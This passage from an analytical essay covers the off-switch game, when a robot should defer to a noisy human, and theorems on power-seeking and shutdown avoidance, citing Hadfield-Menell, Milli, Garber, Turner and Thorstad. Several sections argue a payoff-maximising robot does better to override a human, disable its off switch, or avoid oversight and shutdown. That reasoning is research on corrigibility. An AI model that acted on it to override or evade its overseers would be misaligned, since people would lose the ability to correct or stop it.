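Deferring is the robot's best choice when β is above about 0.46, because the human then prevents more expected harm than she blocks expected benefit. At β = 1, she prevents 0.53 of expected harm and blocks 0.10 of expected benefit. At β = 0.2, she prevents 0.36 and blocks 0.74, so the robot does better not to defer.

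Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain of the action's value has no reason to defer to anyone less than perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a version where the human first communicates her preferences. Overriding a human is sometimes clearly right. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

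Let π(u) be the probability that the human allows an action worth u. If the robot's belief about u follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring over the best alternative is

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\beta\,\pi(u)\,(1-\pi(u))\big]-|\mu|\,P(\text{correction})$$

A correction is any case where the human overrules what the robot would have done by itself. The first term is the benefit from the human's tendency to block bad actions more often than good ones, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is the loss corrections would cause if they were unrelated to the action's value.

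Making robots as uncertain as possible can lead them to defer when they would do better not to. In the example, a robot that wrongly put the chance that the action was good at only 50% would defer even to a human with a β of 0.2, and would get 1.12 instead of 1.5. An overconfident robot that put the chance at 95% would override a human with a β of 1.

### Which mistake about β is worse

Suppose the robot's belief about the action is correct but its estimate of β is wrong. If the human's β is 1 and the robot estimates it as 0.2, the robot acts without a useful check and gets 1.5 instead of 1.93. If the human's β is 0.2 and the robot estimates it as 1, the robot defers to a poor judge and gets 1.12 instead of 1.5. The two errors lower the robot's payoff by 0.43 and 0.38, so on average they are about equally bad.

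The robot that acts alone carries out a bad action 30% of the time, compared with 12% for the robot that defers to the poor judge. Most of the deferring robot's loss comes from good actions that the human blocks. A designer who worries that the payoffs understate the harm of bad actions should therefore prefer a robot that overestimates β. In reward inference, however, underestimating β was the safer error. A system that uses one deliberately low estimate of β for both purposes would be cautious about what people want but too ready to overrule them. A robot that underestimated people's rationality, as Weizsäcker's subjects seemed to underestimate each other's, would have the same problem.

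Rare disasters make this more serious. Suppose the action is worth 3 with probability 0.97 and −20 with probability 0.03. If the robot acts alone, the average payoff is 2.31. A human with a β of 0.2 would stop 98% of the disasters, but deferring to her yields an average of only 1.87 because she also blocks 35% of the good actions. A robot that maximises the average payoff would therefore be correct to override her. Anyone who objects must think the payoffs are wrong or that oversight has some value the game omits.

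The logit formula also implies that people judge better when more is at stake. If all the payoffs in the original example were ten times larger, a human with a β of 0.2 would allow the good action 99.8% of the time and the bad one 2% of the time, so the robot should defer to her. This is plausible if her errors are careless slips. If she doesn't understand what the action would do, raising the stakes may not help. A toddler, for example, would not supervise a car any better if the car were more dangerous. Larger payoffs also often fail to make players more reliable in laboratory experiments, which is a reason to doubt the prediction. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumption that the human's errors follow the logit formula.

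### If the robot also makes mistakes

The robot in the original game chooses perfectly. Suppose instead that a robot that doesn't defer must later make one more choice, between acting and switching off. It learns nothing new before then, and it chooses with logit noise, with λ = 1. The noise counts as mistakes because the payoff is the human's and does not depend on the robot's preferences at that moment.

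The robot will act with probability 82%, so keeping the decision is worth 1.23 instead of 1.5. A robot that foresees this should defer to any human whose β is above about 0.27, whereas one that ignores its own noise defers only above 0.46. If the human's β is 0.3, for example, deferring is worth 1.28, so the robot that ignores its noise keeps the decision and loses 0.05. The loss is always small when the robot has only one later choice between two options.

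Foresight matters much more when there are more steps. If the robot has to choose three times in a row to carry on, with the same noise each time, acting alone is worth only 0.68. Deferring to the human would then be better even if she decided by flipping a coin, because it would be worth 0.75. This assumes that the robot makes no further choices once the human approves an action. If it could also make mistakes while carrying out her decision, deferring would be worth less.

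If the robot will learn the action's true value before its later choice, it will be as well informed as the human, and it should defer exactly when her β is higher than its own λ. With a λ of 0.5, it would get 1.56 by deciding for itself and 1.93 by deferring to a human with a β of 1. A robot that ignored its own noise would expect 2.1 from deciding for itself, so it would not defer.

### What the off-switch game leaves out

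Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, use that source to learn what she wants and then decide. In the example, a reliable robot that could do this would get 2.1, compared with 1.93 from deferring to a human with a β of 1, and deferring would match 2.1 only if the human made no mistakes.

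The game also assumes that deferring does not reduce the payoff. If waiting for an answer reduced it by more than 0.43, the robot should not defer even to the human with a β of 1. The game further assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this last assumption and finds that a robot may have reason to avoid oversight even when the human is perfectly rational.

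In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. Only she knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the robot knows which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always defers, the human's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The pair does better if the robot runs legacy code without asking and defers only when the code is modern, for an average of 1.75. The robot acts alone because it has information that the human lacks, not because her choices are noisy.

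Telling the human more does not always fix the problem. Garber and colleagues show that a robot can always defer if it can tell her everything it has observed, but that letting it tell her only somewhat more than before may make it defer less. In another version of the file example, giving the human more precise information about her own system also makes the robot defer less often. The pair's average payoff never falls in these cases, so whether less deference is bad depends on whether the payoffs capture everything the human cares about.

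*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and learns the human's preferences from them. The best possible robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. If her orders are noisy, the robot can do better by sometimes disobeying. The noisier they are, the more it eventually gains, although it takes longer to learn what she wants.

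A robot that simply picks the preferences that best fit the orders takes the same actions whatever β it assumes. A wrong β can change what the theoretically best robot does, because that robot also has prior beliefs. The robot in the off-switch game has prior beliefs too, since it starts out believing that the action is 70% likely to be good.

Milli and colleagues found that if a robot's model of a person's preferences leaves out something she cares about, the robot may do worse than if it had always obeyed her. Suppose she gives orders partly to keep the house quiet, but the model doesn't include noise levels. Her orders then look like mistakes, so the robot disobeys too often. If it also estimated β from those orders, it would probably conclude that she was irrational and trust her even less. Including irrelevant considerations is safer, because it made the robot more obedient in their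 simulations. They also suggest having the robot obey all orders at first while it checks whether its model can explain them, and keep obeying if the model can't.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, similarly showed that programming errors in a robot's model of rewards can remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands. He argues for systems that would obey these commands as long as one small, verified component worked correctly. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two further reasons why an uncertain AI might not defer. It may not value learning, and even if it does, it may not be certain that it would learn what people really prefer.

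Making humans more rational wouldn't solve all of these problems. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a robot that helps a person build one of two structures from blocks. If the robot starts more than two-thirds confident in the wrong structure, her next block can't stop it from building that structure, even if her β is infinite. Her move at best doubles the odds of the right structure, because the same move would also be reasonable if she wanted the other one.

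### When the AI is the Boltzmann-rational agent

The off-switch game models the human as noisy. Some arguments about AI risk apply logit choice to the AI instead, to answer the objection that real systems will not be perfect optimisers. In 2021 Turner and colleagues proved that for most reward functions, in a certain sense of "most", optimal agents keep their options open and avoid being shut down. They call this power seeking, where power means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved that the result does not require the agents to be optimal.

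They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. The player can go left and die immediately or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Any three different utilities, such as 10, 5 and 0, can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. Death is best in two of them and a fruit is best in the other four, so an optimal agent survives under most assignments.

For a Boltzmann-rational agent, the probability of survival is:

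| Utility of death | Number of assignments | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.7% | 49% | 67% |
| 5 | 2 | 99.3% | 69% | 67% |
| 0 | 2 | above 99.9% | 81% | 67% |
| Average | 6 | 67% | 67% | 67% |

At λ = 1, survival is more likely than death in the same four cases as for the optimal agent. The average probability of survival over all six cases is two-thirds at every λ, because each outcome gets each utility equally often. Noise only changes how much the agent's behaviour depends on its goal. Below a λ of about 0.096, survival is more likely even for agents that value death most, because the agent survives in two of the three outcomes.

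The general theorem compares a small set of outcomes with a larger set that contains several copies of it. Each copy is a different part of the larger set, obtained from the small set by swapping the labels of outcomes. If there are n copies, the utility assignments that make the agent more likely to choose from the larger set outnumber those that make it more likely to choose from the small set by at least n to 1. The theorem requires the agent to be retargetable, which means that swapping the utilities of outcomes can change which ones it brings about, unlike with an agent that always goes left.

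Turner and Tadepalli prove the result for any decision rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the outcomes, and logit choice is one of many such rules. The result even holds for an agent that tries to get the lowest utility it can, since death is the worst outcome in only two of the six cases. The theorem therefore answers the objection that real agents are imperfect. But because agents share the tendency whether they pursue their goals, ignore them or work against them, we can infer little about their motivation from it.

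The kind of noise also matters. Turner and Tadepalli's Boltzmann-rational agent chooses noisily among final outcomes and then reliably brings about the one it chose. They compare a random agent of this type to someone who drives to a randomly chosen destination, rather than someone who turns the steering wheel at random. The agents in AQRE are more like the second driver, because they can slip at every step. Suppose Pac-Man has to pass the ghost at ten places before choosing a fruit, and could step into it at each one. With a λ of 0.1 and death as the worst outcome, an agent that chooses among final outcomes survives 81% of the time, while one that chooses noisily at every step and foresees its mistakes survives about 0.25% of the time. The theorem about outcomes therefore doesn't show that an agent with noisy steps will tend to survive, although such an agent would do much better with a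 higher λ.

Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable. Their example is the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an older learning algorithm could not find its way out of the first room whatever reward it received. An algorithm that explores better can learn to leave if the reward is elsewhere. They present the extension to real-world AI as speculation and note that their results do not prove that anyone will build an AI that seeks power over people.

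### What follows from counting goals

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that these theorems do not support the conclusion that AI systems will disempower humanity. He concentrates on the 2021 version but thinks many of his points apply to its successors. One of his objections is that avoiding shutdown is very different from taking control of the world. An agent can want to stay switched on to help people, and an agent that values keeping its options open need not value them enough to cause a catastrophe.

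Thorstad also argues that the results depend on how the modeller counts outcomes. If designers replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large, inescapable network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep, then by the same reasoning most reward functions would favour entering Dreamland. In the Pac-Man example, splitting death into four outcomes would raise its average probability from one-third to two-thirds, whatever λ is. Thorstad is sympathetic to the reply that a sensible agent would see that all these states are much the same and value them similarly, but he points out that this reply abandons the counting argument that made shutdown look unlikely.

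This is the red bus/blue bus problem again. It is worse for a logit agent, because duplicates of an inferior option do not affect an optimal agent with a fixed goal.

Thorstad's third objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on rearranged versions of them. If it values shutdown most, it will usually choose shutdown, no matter how many other utility assignments would lead it to do something else. Counting assignments is informative only if training is about equally likely to produce each of them, and the theorem doesn't show that. Thorstad doubts that training will produce badly misaligned goals, partly because GPT-4o, when he asked, refused to give people tumours to speed up a cure for cancer. This is weak evidence about what a model would do, since Blandfort and Pawar found that models understate how often they behave badly.

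*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals, but argues that this idea is more likely to predict what AI systems do if they have opportunities to gain absolute or nearly absolute power.

A more direct argument about shutdown doesn't rely on counting. Developers choose rewards to get useful work from a system, and most useful tasks require the system to stay on. Suppose an AI values finishing its task 2 units more than being switched off, cares about nothing else and follows logit choice with a λ of 1. It will avoid shutdown 88% of the time when it can. More noise would make it accept shutdown more often, but never more than half the time. The off-switch game changes this result by giving the AI a different goal, which leads it to treat the human's decision as evidence about whether the task is worth finishing.
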